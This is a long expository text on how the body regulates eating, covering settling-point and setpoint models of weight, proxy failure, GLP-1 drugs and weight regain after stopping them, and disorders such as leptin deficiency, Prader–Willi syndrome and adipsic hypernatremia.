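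Cutting the vagus nerve removes most of the stretch signal and much of the effect of CCK, but it often doesn't make meals permanently larger. *The Phantom Satiation Hypothesis of Bariatric Surgery* (Gautron, 2021) reports that animals can overeat after the operation, but this often passes, and in the long term many eat smaller meals more often. People who had the operation for ulcers often reported a lack of hunger.

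Gautron suggests that the brain reorganises after losing the vagus nerve and produces a false sense of fullness, much as amputees feel a missing limb. This is speculative, and the operation also disturbs the stomach's movements and can make an animal feel unwell. More selective experiments support the ordinary view that stretching the stomach makes an animal feel full. Mutant mice without the vagal stretch receptors eat larger meals, and artificially activating these receptors ends a meal.

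### Does the body defend a particular weight?

The intake of West's rats recovered, as if regulated around a setpoint, but their weight did not fully recover during the infusions. They lost 12.4 grams on the first day of CCK, then grew at their earlier rate and did not catch up until the infusions stopped. Rats defending a particular weight should have overeaten for a while. This is only weak evidence against a defended weight, because some of the loss was probably food and water in the gut, and CCK may have prevented the rats from overeating.

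In 1977 David Wirtshafter and Jack Davis, who had also studied learned restraint in sham feeding, argued that stable weight requires no setpoint. Geary (2018), in *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony*, supplies the equations for their model. In a compact form,

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = g\,(s - hW)$$

where $W$ is weight, $s$ is how strongly the food stimulates eating, $h$ is how strongly weight inhibits it, and $g$ converts the difference into weight change. Weight stops changing when $hW = s$, at the settling point $s/h$.

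If an experimenter starves a rat with a settling point of 400 grams down to 360 grams, the inhibition $hW$ is weaker than $s$, so the rat eats more and returns to 400. It seems to defend 400 grams, although its brain contains no representation of that number. If tastier food raises $s$ by 10%, the rat settles at 440 grams and will return to that weight instead.

A simple setpoint model adds a reference value $r$ and a response strength $u$:

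$$\frac{dW}{dt} = g\,[\,s + u(r - hW)\,]$$

On an unchanging diet, this is the same equation as before with different constants, so we cannot distinguish the models from weight records alone. In the setpoint model, food with a constant appeal $s$ also holds $hW$ above its target $r$ by $s/u$. Wirtshafter and Davis concluded that the simpler model was preferable until someone found a neural setpoint, and Geary writes that nobody had found one by 2018.

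Rats with damage to the ventromedial hypothalamus become obese on ordinary food, but they keep the same weight as undamaged rats if the food is unpleasant enough. The settling-point model easily explains this with a lower $s$. It explains less easily why many people persistently regain weight after dieting, which Geary thinks a changed setpoint would explain more simply. Some researchers combine the models by including a setpoint that matters only at dangerously low weights. Geary replies that inhibition could change more steeply at those weights without any setpoint.

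In Keramati and Gutkin's model, too, very palatable food keeps an animal above its setpoint. So even if the model is right, the weight an animal maintains does not reveal its setpoint.

### How much a second signal helps

Suppose the brain estimates the energy in a meal from both the stomach and the intestine. The stomach estimate has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 80 kcal and the intestinal estimate one of 60 kcal, and the two errors are independent. The best average weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared error:

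$$w_{\text{stomach}} = \frac{60^2}{80^2 + 60^2} = 0.36, \qquad w_{\text{intestine}} = 0.64$$

If the stomach estimate is 500 kcal and the intestinal estimate is 400, the combined estimate is 436. Its typical error is

$$\sqrt{0.36^2 \times 80^2 + 0.64^2 \times 60^2} = 48 \text{ kcal}$$

which is lower than that of either signal alone, because independent errors partly cancel.

Averaging does not cancel errors with a common cause. If two signals have the same typical error $\sigma$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of their average is $\sigma\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. With $\sigma = 60$ kcal, this is 42 kcal when the errors are independent, 52 kcal when the correlation is 0.5, and 60 kcal when it is 1, in which case the second signal adds nothing. If the errors of every pair of signals have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of signals cannot bring the error below 42 kcal,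 which two independent signals already achieve.

Satiety signals share causes of error. CCK changes the activity of the stretch receptors, so a disturbance in one can affect the other. A fatty diet may weaken several signals together, leaving an animal with as many signals as before but less protection from them. *Leptin Resistance in Vagal Afferent Neurons Inhibits Cholecystokinin Signaling and Satiation* links a poor response to leptin with a poor response to CCK in the same nerve cells of obese rats. In *Potato-Resistant Starch Supplementation Improves Microbiota Dysbiosis, Inflammation, and Gut–Brain Signaling*, a low dose of CCK reduced the two-hour intake of rats on chow from 9.6 to 7.9 grams, but rats on a high-fat diet ate 6.6 grams with or without it.

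Instead of averaging, the brain could wait for all signals to agree before ending a meal. Suppose each of two signals indicates fullness too early in 10% of meals and fails to indicate real fullness in another 10%:

| Rule for ending the meal | Stops too early | Fails to stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals must indicate fullness, independent errors | 1% | 19% |
| Either signal is enough, independent errors | 19% | 1% |
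| Either rule, errors that always occur together | 10% | 10% |

Requiring all satiety signals to agree before the animal stops eating protects against a fake fullness signal, but one broken signal can then keep the animal eating. Averaging the signals is a compromise, since a fake signal shifts the average only in proportion to its weight.

Animals do not seem to need satiety signals from both the stomach and the intestine to stop eating, since the intestine alone could end a meal in monkeys and the stomach alone could in rats. But the signals do strengthen each other. Moran and Schwartz, in *Microstructural analysis of synergistic interactions in the control of meal size*, note that CCK suppresses eating more strongly when there is salt water in the stomach. *The Effects of a Normal Rate versus a Slow Intervalled Rate* cites a study in which food reduced later intake only when it stimulated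 both the mouth and the gut. These results would make sense if the brain adds up the signals and ends the meal when the total passes a threshold. A strong enough fake signal could then end a meal by itself.

### When a measure becomes a target

The calculation above assumes that errors are accidental. But an animal that chooses foods by taste will tend to find those whose taste predicts the most benefit, including any that provide less than their taste predicts. A related problem in economics is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* also gives Marilyn Strathern's better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

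John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) call such cases proxy failure and propose a general theory of them in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. Their opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where the colonial government tried to reduce the number of rats by paying for rat tails. Soon live rats without tails appeared in the city, and some residents bred rats for the money.

In the theory, a regulator has a goal but rewards or selects "agents" according to a proxy. Pressure towards failure arises under two conditions:

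- The proxy has consequences for the agents, so that whatever raises it becomes more common.
- The system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that do not serve the goal.

Agents can game a proxy without intending to cheat. John and colleagues apply the theory to addiction, where the agents are representations of possible actions competing for influence in the brain. A drug raises dopamine, the proxy for value, without the usual benefit, and so strengthens the actions that lead to the drug. John and colleagues also list sweetness as a proxy for nutrition.

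Several commentators gave examples of proxies that were poor from the start, which John and colleagues call open proxy failure in their reply. They reserve closed proxy failure for a proxy that gets worse because something is optimising it. Sham feeding is open failure, since the experimenter breaks the link between taste and energy. Closed failure would require pressure from choice, as when people keep buying the sweeter of two products and manufacturers respond. John and colleagues suggest that relying more on the proxy may help in open failure but tends to make closed failure worse. However, relying more on taste would not help a sham-fed animal.

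Other commentators questioned the theory's use of goals. Nonacs argued that a peahen choosing a showy mate may be pursuing the right goal after all, because her sons will be attractive too. Pernu preferred the language of control systems and pointed out that addiction is a success for the dopamine system. John and colleagues accept that failure depends on which goal one assigns to which regulator. This makes the theory hard to refute, because redescribing the goal can often turn a failure into a success. The problem is smaller for hunger and thirst, because survival is a goal that does not depend on how anyone describes the system.

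It is also unclear whether proxies in biology fail often enough to support the theory. Most animals on their natural diet regulate themselves well with the signals in the satiety cascade. John and colleagues predict only a pressure towards failure, which other forces can resist. They expect natural selection to limit failure when it also acts on the regulator, and an animal whose sense of taste often misled it would leave fewer offspring. But they collected examples of failure rather than a representative sample of proxies, so their evidence cannot show whether failure or success is more common. They also acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested their claim that more complex systems are more prone to failure. The theory is more useful for identifying where a bodily signal is vulnerable. For example, calorie-free sweeteners can mislead taste because they are too recent for natural selection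 to have adapted taste to them.

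## GLP-1 drugs: sending the satiety signal without the meal

Glucagon-like peptide-1 (GLP-1) is a hormone the intestine releases after a meal. Drugs that imitate it, such as semaglutide, can keep people eating less for more than a year, whereas rats given cholecystokinin (CCK) at every meal soon made up for the smaller meals by eating more often. The drugs' lasting effect is surprising because the gut's own GLP-1 seems to have little effect on body weight.

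### A weak hormone and a strong drug

According to *The Regulation of Peripheral Metabolism by Gut-Derived Hormones*, the gut typically releases GLP-1 within 10 to 15 minutes of a meal. An enzyme breaks the hormone down within minutes, so it probably acts mostly on nearby cells and nerves. Beutler (2026), in *GLP-1 physiology and pharmacology along the gut-brain axis*, describes mice whose guts could not make GLP-1. They had almost none in their blood but ate normal amounts and kept a normal weight. Rats with fewer GLP-1 receptors on the vagus nerve ate larger but less frequent meals.

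The brain also makes GLP-1, mainly in brainstem GCG neurons that respond when the gut stretches. These neurons help limit large meals, but the drugs work without them. Mice lacking these neurons still ate less on semaglutide.

The drugs are modified versions of GLP-1 that last much longer. Semaglutide has a half-life of about seven days, so with weekly injections its level falls by only about half between doses, whether or not the person has eaten.

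The drugs' duration only partly explains their strength. People who received natural GLP-1 by infusion under the skin for six weeks lost only about 2% of their weight. The drugs provide a much stronger signal and can enter parts of the brain that lack a blood-brain barrier. With repeated doses, they also reach some deeper regions.

### The hindbrain

GLP-1 drugs cause weight loss mainly by acting on the brain. Beutler reports that obese mice without GLP-1 receptors in the brain lost no weight on liraglutide, an older GLP-1 drug, while mice without these receptors on the vagus nerve lost as much as usual. GLP-1 can't slow stomach emptying without the vagal receptors, so slower emptying is unlikely to be the main cause of the weight loss.

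Yacawych, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A single dorsal vagal complex circuit mediates the aversive and anorectic responses*, compared two neighbouring regions of the hindbrain: the nucleus of the solitary tract, which helps to end ordinary meals, and the area postrema, which detects toxins in the blood and can trigger vomiting. When they silenced the neurons that have GLP-1 receptors in the nucleus of the solitary tract, mice on fatty food ate about 25% more and gained almost twice as much weight over six weeks. Silencing such neurons in the area postrema did not change normal eating, although the silencing was incomplete.

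The researchers then bred mice without GLP-1 receptors and restored them in one region at a time:

| Where the mice had GLP-1 receptors | Fall in eating in the 4 hours after liraglutide | Lasting weight loss in obese mice |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, as normal | About 80% | Yes |
| Area postrema only | About 60% | Yes |
| Nucleus of the solitary tract only | About 35% | No |
| Nowhere | No significant fall | No |

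Semaglutide gave the same pattern of lasting weight loss, as did tirzepatide, which also activates the receptor for another gut hormone, GIP. In mice with GLP-1 receptors only in the nucleus of the solitary tract, liraglutide slowed stomach emptying but did not reduce weight, which is further evidence that slower emptying is not enough to cause weight loss.

In mice with GLP-1 receptors only in the area postrema, liraglutide also caused a taste aversion, which suggests it made them feel sick. So in mice, the drugs seem to reduce weight through neurons that respond to poisons but have no detectable role in ending a normal meal, and the signal they send may be more like sickness than like a meal.

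*The agony and the efficacy* argues that nausea and satiety are separable, because few hindbrain neurons respond to both and the drugs can still reduce eating when the area postrema's aversive pathway is inhibited. This fits the short-term results of Yacawych and colleagues, whose mice ate less for four hours when only the nucleus of the solitary tract had receptors. The disagreement is about lasting weight loss. Earlier studies found that liraglutide still caused weight loss in rats with a damaged area postrema. Yacawych and colleagues suggest that this damage opens the blood-brain barrier and lets the drug reach other neurons, but they did not test this.

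The area postrema may also contain its own satiety cells. In earlier recordings, 41% of its neurons with GLP-1 receptors responded to food in the stomach, and different ones responded to a gut irritant. This could explain why some people lose weight without feeling sick.

### Fullness before the first bite

The drugs also affect the hypothalamus. They quiet AgRP neurons indirectly, and artificially stimulating those neurons partly restores eating in mice given a GLP-1 drug. But destroying the arcuate nucleus neurons that have GLP-1 receptors did not prevent weight loss on semaglutide.

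*GLP-1 increases preingestive satiation via hypothalamic circuits in mice and humans* (2024) examined a neighbouring region, the dorsomedial hypothalamus. Neurons there with GLP-1 receptors became active before mice ate, and stimulating them with light made the mice stop eating. A GLP-1 drug increased the neurons' activity only while the mice were seeking or eating food. At least in these cells, the drug seems to strengthen the response to food rather than send a constant false signal that the animal has eaten.

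The same study gave 40 people with obesity rising doses of liraglutide over four weeks. They answered questions about their appetite at four points in a test meal, including before the food reached their mouths. Half took the test before starting the drug and again at the end of the four weeks, and the other half took it on the drug and again two weeks after stopping. People reported feeling fuller before eating when they were on liraglutide.

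Two problems weaken this human result. The participants recorded their own doses in a diary, so they knew when they were taking the drug and may have expected to feel full. The study's data files also show that the researchers excluded anyone who ate over 30 grams more on liraglutide than in the control test, which makes a drop in appetite easier to find. After all exclusions and two withdrawals, the analysis covered 28 people.

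Yacawych and colleagues note that restoring GLP-1 receptors only in the dorsomedial hypothalamus let the drugs reduce eating briefly but did not produce lasting weight loss.

### How much weight people lose

The main semaglutide trial, STEP 1, enrolled 1,961 adults with a body mass index of at least 30, or at least 27 with a weight-related illness. *GLP1-RA and SGLT2-i* describes the treatment as 2.4 mg of semaglutide a week for 68 weeks, with diet counselling every four weeks and 150 minutes of exercise a week. The trial compared this with a placebo.

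The newest drugs cause greater weight loss. Retatrutide, a weekly injection from Eli Lilly, activates the receptors for GLP-1, GIP and glucagon. BioSpace's *Lilly preps FDA run for ‘triple-G’ weight loss drug* gives results from three large trials, in which people on placebo lost between 2.2% and 4% of their body weight.

| Drug | People measured | Length of treatment | Average weight loss |
|---|---|---|---|
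| Semaglutide, 2.4 mg | STEP 1 participants whom researchers followed after treatment | 68 weeks | 17.3% |
| Tirzepatide, 15 mg | SURMOUNT-1 participants whom researchers followed after treatment | 176 weeks | 22.9% |
| Retatrutide, highest dose | Adults without diabetes (TRIUMPH-1) | 80 weeks | 28.3% |
| Retatrutide, 12 mg | Adults with type 2 diabetes (TRIUMPH-2) | 80 weeks | 20.8% |
| Retatrutide, 12 mg | Adults with severe obesity and heart disease (TRIUMPH-3) | 80 weeks | 22.6% |

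These figures do not allow a fair ranking of the drugs because the trials differed in length and participants, and the semaglutide and tirzepatide figures cover only some of the participants. *Lilly's triple agonist, retatrutide, successful in two additional Phase 3 obesity trials* (2026) reports Eli Lilly's own analysis of TRIUMPH-2, which estimates the effect in people who stay on the drug, so the average weight loss for everyone who starts it may be lower. Retatrutide may also raise energy expenditure through the glucagon receptor, in which case reduced appetite would not account for all of the weight loss.

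Eli Lilly already sells a weight-loss pill, Foundayo (orforglipron), and plans to apply for US approval of retatrutide in early 2027. In November 2026, the company announced substantial weight loss in a mid-stage trial that combined tirzepatide with eloralintide, which imitates the satiety hormone amylin (*Lilly to present new data across Zepbound, Foundayo, EloraTZP and retatrutide*, 2026).

### Weight returns when the signal stops

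Withdrawal trials show whether the effect of these drugs lasts after people stop taking them. In STEP 4, everyone took semaglutide for 20 weeks and lost an average of 10.6% of their body weight, according to *Weight Regain After Liraglutide, Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Interruption*. The researchers then randomly switched some of them to placebo. Over the next 48 weeks, this group gained 6.9%, while those still on semaglutide lost another 7.9%.

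SURMOUNT-4 used the same design with tirzepatide. *Do Patients Receiving GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Weight Loss Require Structured Dietetic* reports that participants lost 20.9% of their body weight in 36 weeks. Over the following year, those switched to placebo gained 14.0%, and those who continued lost another 5.5%. *Weight Regain After Discontinuation of GLP-1 and GIP/GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* (Marchetti, Campisano and colleagues, 2026) rated these two trials at low risk of bias.

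Tirzepatide users and people in STEP 4 regained similar shares of the weight they had lost. The regain after tirzepatide seems twice as large because those users had lost more. Someone who starts at 100 kg and loses 20.9% weighs 79.1 kg. If they then gain 14%, they weigh 90.2 kg, so they have regained about 53% of what they lost. The same calculation for STEP 4 gives 58%. In the STEP 1 extension, people regained 11.6 of the 17.3 percentage points they had lost, or 67%, in the year after stopping.

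Budini, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory of weight regain after cessation of GLP-1 receptor agonists*, combined six trials with 3,236 participants. They fitted the share of lost weight that people had regained $t$ weeks after stopping with the curve

$$R(t) = A\,(1 - e^{-kt})$$

where $A$ is the final share regained and $k$ sets the speed. Their estimates were $A = 75.3\%$ and $k = 0.0302$ per week, so people regain half of that final share in about 23 weeks. The curve reaches 60% after a year and about 72% after two.

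West, Scragg and colleagues (2026), in *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management*, fitted a straight line instead. They estimated that people who stop semaglutide or tirzepatide regain 0.8 kg a month and return to their original weight after about a year and a half. Their one-year estimate is a regain of 9.9 kg of the 14.7 kg lost, or 67%, which is close to the other analysis. The two estimates differ widely for the second year, for which there is hardly any data on these drugs. The curve is more plausible than the line because weight gain must slow down at some point, but this does not show that weight will level off below where it started.

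### What does the drug change?

A GLP-1 drug might act as a false report of a meal. It might instead lower the weight that the body defends, or make food less rewarding. The settling-point model from the previous section helps to show what the weight data can say about these possibilities. If the drug adds a constant inhibition $d$ to eating, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = g\,(s - d - hW)$$

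If a person's weight normally settles at 120 kg, a drug with $d$ equal to 15% of $s$ moves the settling point to 102 kg. As the person loses weight, the inhibition from body weight, $hW$, weakens until intake again matches expenditure. Weight then plateaus even though the drug is still working. When the person stops the drug, weight climbs back along the kind of curve Budini and colleagues fitted, with $k = gh$.

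A setpoint model in which the drug lowers the defended weight produces the same plateau and regain. However, the trials are evidence against a complete and permanent change in the defended weight, since most of the lost weight returns. *Weight Reduction with GLP-1 Agonists and Paths for Discontinuation* suggests that the drug may partly shift the settling point, because regain in the STEP 1 extension slowed while people were still 5.6% below their starting weight. But they might have kept some new habits, or might not have finished regaining weight.

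Experiments in mice give a reason to think that the drugs add a satiety signal rather than lower the defended weight. Yacawych and colleagues found that liraglutide cut lean mice's eating by about 40% on the first day, but their intake and weight then drifted back towards normal despite continued treatment. In obese mice the effect lasted. If the drug lowered the defended weight, the lean mice should have stayed at the lower weight too. Instead, their hunger seems to have grown until it overcame the drug, perhaps because their leptin fell. *Additive effects of GLY-200 (oral pharmacologic duodenal exclusion therapy) and GLP-1R agonist* reports that mice taken off semaglutide ate more than untreated mice and nearly caught up with them in weight, which would be expected under either explanation.

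People on semaglutide do not report the increased hunger that usually follows weight loss. This could mean that their bodies now defend a lower weight, or that the drug masks a hunger that is still there. Energy expenditure could help distinguish these explanations. If the defended weight has fallen, expenditure should fall only by the amount expected for a smaller body. If the drug just masks hunger, expenditure should fall further, as it does in dieters.

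The drugs also seem to reduce the appeal of food. *Tirzepatide for obesity without diabetes* notes that they change activity in human brain regions related to food reward. But in the homeostatic learning model, food would become less rewarding even if the drug only made the body seem better fed. If drive is the square of the deficit, a mouthful that reduces the deficit by 1 gives a reward of 9 at a deficit of 5 and only 3 at a deficit of 2. Lowering the palatability bonus by 6 would reduce the reward by the same amount. Comparing plain and delicious foods with equal energy could distinguish the two explanations. A change in the sensed deficit should lower the reward of both foods equally, while a weaker palatability bonus should mainly affect the delicious one.

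### Why the body does not eat its way around the drug

Semaglutide stays in the body between meals, so a person cannot compensate by eating again once the signal wears off, as the CCK rats did. But a constant signal is not always enough, since CCK infusions between meals only delayed the rats' recovery. The strength of GLP-1 drugs and their access to the area postrema probably matter as well.

How much fat the subjects start with may matter just as much. The CCK studies used ordinary rats, while the large drug trials enrolled people with excess fat. Lean mice on liraglutide compensated within days, rather like the CCK rats. A fairer comparison would give CCK and a GLP-1 drug continuously to both lean and obese animals. GLP-1 drugs may work so well partly because people with obesity can lose a lot of weight before their bodies resist strongly.

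### Choosing to alter one's own satiety

A GLP-1 drug does the reverse of sham feeding by making a person feel satisfied after less food. In both cases the sensed state differs from the true one, but the person taking the drug knows this and chose it. They can also check the result with scales and blood tests, which do not depend on the altered signal.

The person's goal also differs from the one satiety signals serve best. Those signals seem better at preventing starvation than at limiting surplus, so they are poorly suited to someone surrounded by cheap, energy-rich food. Beutler describes lower mortality and benefits for the heart, kidneys and liver, with some of these effects independent of weight loss. Taking the drug is not wireheading, because people do not take it to feel the reward of eating and, if anything, give up some of that reward for something they value more.

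For some people, the drug may make the sensed state more accurate. Suppose a person has a surplus of 10 units and their sensor cannot register more than 2. A drug that adds 8 to the reading corrects it. But if the person loses the whole surplus and keeps taking the same dose, the reading will show a surplus of 8 when their body is at the setpoint. Someone therefore has to monitor the true state and adjust the dose as it changes.

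One study found that 53.6% of people taking GLP-1 drugs had stopped within a year and 72.2% within two. Budini and colleagues attribute the high rate of stopping to side effects, insurance limits and prescribing rules, so people who stop have not necessarily changed their minds about the goal.

### When eating falls too far

Hunger normally signals that a person is eating too little, and these drugs weaken that signal. The New York Sun's *Zepbound Maker Eli Lilly Reports Patients Achieved Dramatic Weight Loss* reports that some people left a trial of Lilly's newest obesity drug because they had lost so much weight. Nausea and other gut problems can make people eat even less. Yacawych and colleagues report these problems in nearly two-thirds of patients, although Beutler says they are usually mild and lead only about 5% to stop taking the drugs.

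People who lose weight also lose lean tissue, including muscle, and stronger drugs could make this loss larger. If a quarter of the lost weight is lean tissue, a 100 kg person who loses 15% of their weight would lose 3.75 kg of lean tissue, and one who loses 28.3% would lose about 7.1 kg. Beutler thinks older patients and those with type 2 diabetes are at particular risk of losing too much muscle.

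Losing lean tissue does not always make people weaker. Physical function improves in many patients on these drugs, perhaps because they have less weight to carry. Marchetti and colleagues therefore recommend that studies measure strength and function directly. They also cite professional advice to screen patients for malnutrition and make sure they get enough protein, vitamins and minerals, since a person with little appetite may not notice a shortage.

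Exercise may help people preserve muscle and keep the weight off. A year after the treatments ended in the S-LiTE trial, people who had combined liraglutide with supervised exercise had kept off 5.1 kg more than people who had taken liraglutide alone. But many participants dropped out, so the true benefit could be smaller.

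## Disorders in which regulation follows a wrong signal

GLP-1 drugs add a satiety signal to a body whose other signals mostly work. In some disorders, a signal is missing, blocked or misleading from the start, and the person usually can't tell. These disorders are most informative when only one part of the signalling pathway has failed, because doctors can sometimes repair it and see whether behaviour returns to normal.

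| Condition | True state | Signal | Behaviour | Effect of correcting the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited leptin deficiency | Large fat stores | No working leptin | Constant hunger | Eating falls within days |
| Prader–Willi syndrome, a genetic disorder | Often large fat stores | Uncertain | Constant hunger from childhood | Not yet possible |
| Antibodies against the brain's thirst sensors | Blood too concentrated | No thirst | Too little drinking | Not yet possible; drinking to a schedule can replace thirst |
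| Unawareness of low blood sugar | Too little glucose | Weak or late warning symptoms | The person doesn't eat in time | Symptoms partly return |
| Overbreathing before a dive | Oxygen running out | Carbon dioxide still low | The diver stays under | Normal breathing beforehand preserves the warning |

### Children without leptin

*Effects of Recombinant Leptin Therapy in a Child with Congenital Leptin Deficiency* (Farooqi, Jebb and colleagues, 1999) describes a nine-year-old girl who weighed 94.4 kg. Fat made up 59% of her weight, compared with 17–23% in a typical child of her age. A mutation in both copies of her leptin gene left her with no detectable leptin. She was always hungry and became disruptive when adults refused her food.

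The researchers gave her leptin once a day, at a dose meant to bring her leptin to only 10% of the level expected for someone with that much fat. Within a week she was eating about as much as her siblings and had stopped secretly looking for food. Her intake at a test meal fell from 1,600 to 930 kcal. Over a year she lost 16.4 kg, 95% of it fat. Her total energy expenditure hardly changed, so she lost the weight by eating less.

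After one week she still had nearly all her fat, so her true state was almost the same, but the signal had changed and her behaviour changed with it.

The test meal contained only 1,670 kcal, so she might have eaten more before treatment if more food had been available. Farooqi, Matarese and colleagues used a 4,400 kcal meal instead in *Beneficial effects of leptin on obesity, T cell hyporesponsiveness, and neuroendocrine/metabolic dysfunction* (2002), and report that intake fell by 45–84% in three children, including this girl, after two months of leptin.

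Neither study had a placebo group, so the families' expectations could have affected how the children ate. But one boy provided an accidental test after about two years of treatment, when he began making antibodies that blocked the injected leptin. His hunger returned, and his weight rose from 32.7 to 45.3 kg in four months. The antibodies then stopped blocking leptin, the doctors raised his dose, and eight months later he weighed 36.2 kg. Whenever one of the children regained fat, the parents had noticed more hunger two to four weeks earlier, as one would expect if a weaker signal caused the eating.

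Leptin probably works by changing how strongly other signals restrain eating. Some of those signals still worked in the untreated children, who lost their appetite as usual when they had an infection. Leptin also seems to affect how attractive food is. *Association of Leptin With Food Cue-Induced Activation in Human Reward Pathways* describes a 2007 study of two adolescents whose brains were scanned before and after their first leptin treatment. Before treatment, pictures of food strongly activated the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, even when the adolescents had just eaten.

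After four years of leptin replacement, fat still made up 48.6% of the girl's weight. Adults have responded better to doses chosen to produce normal leptin levels. In one group, the average body mass index fell from 51.2 to 26.9 in 18 months. The girl's dose may have been too low, although her antibodies make her leptin measurements hard to interpret.

### Leptin that is present but does not work

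A normal leptin test does not rule out this kind of disorder. *Severe Early-Onset Obesity Due to Bioinactive Leptin Caused by a p.N103K Mutation* (Wabitsch, Funcke and colleagues, 2015) describes a brother and sister with severe obesity and plenty of leptin in their blood. Doctors had tried with little success to change the girl's eating behaviour and her interaction with her mother.

A mutation had changed one amino acid in the children's leptin, so it could not bind to its receptor. The blood test detected the leptin but could not show whether it worked, so the doctors were in effect relying on a faulty proxy too. Injections of working leptin let the children feel full after normal amounts of food. In eight weeks the girl's weight fell from 77.9 to 71.7 kg and the boy's from 50.4 to 46.6 kg.

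Some mutant leptins also block the receptor. *Rare Antagonistic Leptin Variants and Severe, Early-Onset Obesity* (2023) describes two unrelated children whose leptin bound to the receptor but barely activated it. Working leptin had to compete with this faulty hormone, so the doctors started with high doses and gradually lowered them. Both children eventually reached a nearly normal weight. Lower doses may have been enough later because a child with less fat produces less of the faulty leptin.

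In generalised lipodystrophy, the body has very little fat tissue and therefore little leptin. The low leptin accurately reflects the lack of fat tissue, but it is a poor guide to how much energy is available, because the body can't store fat normally and it builds up in the blood and liver instead. *Precision Pharmacotherapy for Childhood Obesity* notes that low leptin contributes to severe insulin resistance and high blood fats in these patients, and that leptin replacement is an established treatment.

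### Hypothalamic damage and Prader–Willi syndrome

Leptin replacement works only if the brain can respond to it. Tumours near the pituitary gland, or surgery to remove them, can damage the hypothalamus and leave people hungry and gaining weight despite large fat stores. Adding leptin can do little for them if the cells that should respond are gone. This damage usually affects several circuits at once, so researchers can rarely tell from it which one matters.

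Prader–Willi syndrome may involve a similar failure. It affects about 1 in 20,000 births and results from the loss of genes that are normally active only on the father's copy of chromosome 15. *Appetite- and Weight-Regulating Neuroendocrine Circuitry in Hypothalamic Obesity* describes parents who have to lock fridges and cupboards at night.

The disorder changes with age. *Approach to the Patient With Prader–Willi Syndrome* describes babies who feed poorly and later gain too much weight while eating normally. Intense hunger follows, and some older adults eventually feel full more easily. A false hunger signal can't explain the early weight gain, which seems to come partly from lower energy expenditure.

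People with the syndrome have very high levels of ghrelin, but the evidence is mostly against this being the cause of their hunger. *Therapeutic Potential of Targeting the Ghrelin Pathway* reports that total ghrelin is high in affected children long before they start overeating. Total ghrelin includes the inactive form, so this doesn't rule out a later rise in the active one. In a 16-week randomised trial, octreotide greatly lowered ghrelin without changing appetite or body mass. Octreotide also changes many other hormones, which could have hidden a benefit from lowering ghrelin.

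Livoletide, a more selective drug formerly called AZP-531, imitates inactive ghrelin and is meant to counteract the active form. *AZP-531, an unacylated ghrelin analog, improves food-related behavior* reports a 14-day trial of 47 patients in which those who received the drug scored better on a hunger questionnaire. But *Clinical Trials in Prader–Willi Syndrome* reports that a later trial of 158 patients found no benefit. The larger trial is better evidence, and together with the octreotide result it makes high ghrelin an unlikely main cause.

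Researchers still disagree about the main fault. *Patient advocacy group perspectives on treatment priorities and clinical trials* describes a dispute between those who blame a failure of satiety and those who think food is too rewarding. Brain scans have also found an unusually small hypothalamus, which could affect both satiety and food reward.

In March 2025, US regulators approved diazoxide choline (Vykat XR) for hunger in Prader–Willi syndrome. The drug opens a potassium channel that can make neurons less active. Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Results from Phase III Trial of once-daily diazoxide choline controlled release (DCCR)* reports that the drug's first large trial, with 127 people, did not show a significant effect on hunger after 13 weeks. Clinical Trial Vanguard's *Soleno announces successful pivotal study results for VYKAT* describes a later trial in which 77 people already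 taking the drug either continued or switched to placebo for 16 weeks. Hunger worsened significantly more in those who switched, and their weight change was 1.6 kg less favourable.

This is good evidence that the drug helps people who stay on it, but weaker evidence about new patients, because people who got no benefit or had bad side effects were less likely to still be taking it when the trial began. The company withdrew its European application in April 2026, according to IPWSO (2026), an international Prader–Willi organisation.

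Other treatments have done less well. A nasal spray of carbetocin, a drug that imitates the hormone oxytocin, was no better than placebo in a trial that ended in 2025 (Prader-Willi Syndrome News' *PWS-related hyperphagia drug ACP-101 fails to meet trial goals*). BioWorld reports that Aardvark Therapeutics paused its trial of ARD-101 in March 2026. Early results for setmelanotide, which activates a receptor that leptin normally acts on indirectly, look better, but nine of the 17 participants were also taking diazoxide choline (Prader-Willi Syndrome News' *Setmelanotide successfully targeting extreme hunger, obesity in PWS trial*), so it's hard to tell how much setmelanotide contributed.

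None of these treatments has restored normal eating as leptin did in the children who lacked it. The overeating in Prader–Willi syndrome may still come from a single faulty signal, but nobody has found one.

### Dangerous blood concentration without thirst

Antibodies can reach the brain regions that sense blood concentration, which lie outside the blood-brain barrier. *Brain sodium sensing for regulation of thirst, salt appetite, and blood pressure* describes a girl who felt no thirst despite very high blood sodium. She had a tumour whose cells carried Na<sub>x</sub>, a protein the brain uses to sense sodium. Her immune system had made antibodies against Na<sub>x</sub>, probably in response to the tumour, and the antibodies seem to have damaged two of these regions, the subfornical organ and organum vasculosum.

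The researchers injected the girl's antibodies into healthy mice, which then drank too little and released too little vasopressin. The antibodies were therefore enough to cause the disorder. The experiment also showed that the disorder is so dangerous because it damages sensors that both thirst and vasopressin release depend on, which weakens two separate defences against dehydration.

About 30 patients are known to have this disorder without visible brain damage that would explain it, according to the *Case report* of an adolescent with psychosis and no thirst. The adolescent and 20 other patients had antibodies against the subfornical organ. Most people with the broader condition of high sodium without thirst have visible brain damage from injury, tumours or inflammation (*Sodium sensing in the brain*).

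*Autoimmunity Related to Adipsic Hypernatremia and ROHHAD Syndrome* describes the fault as a raised threshold. A person with a raised threshold should still become thirsty if their blood gets concentrated enough, whereas someone with destroyed sensors may never do so. Either patient can drink measured amounts on a schedule and have regular blood tests.

The threshold can also be too low. In reset osmostat, the body keeps blood sodium steady at perhaps 128 mmol/l instead of the normal 135–145. If the person drinks extra water, the kidneys remove it and sodium returns to 128. This resembles the constant sensor error in the homeostatic model, where regulation works well around the wrong value. A low threshold is not always a fault, since pregnancy lowers the thresholds for thirst and vasopressin release in healthy women.

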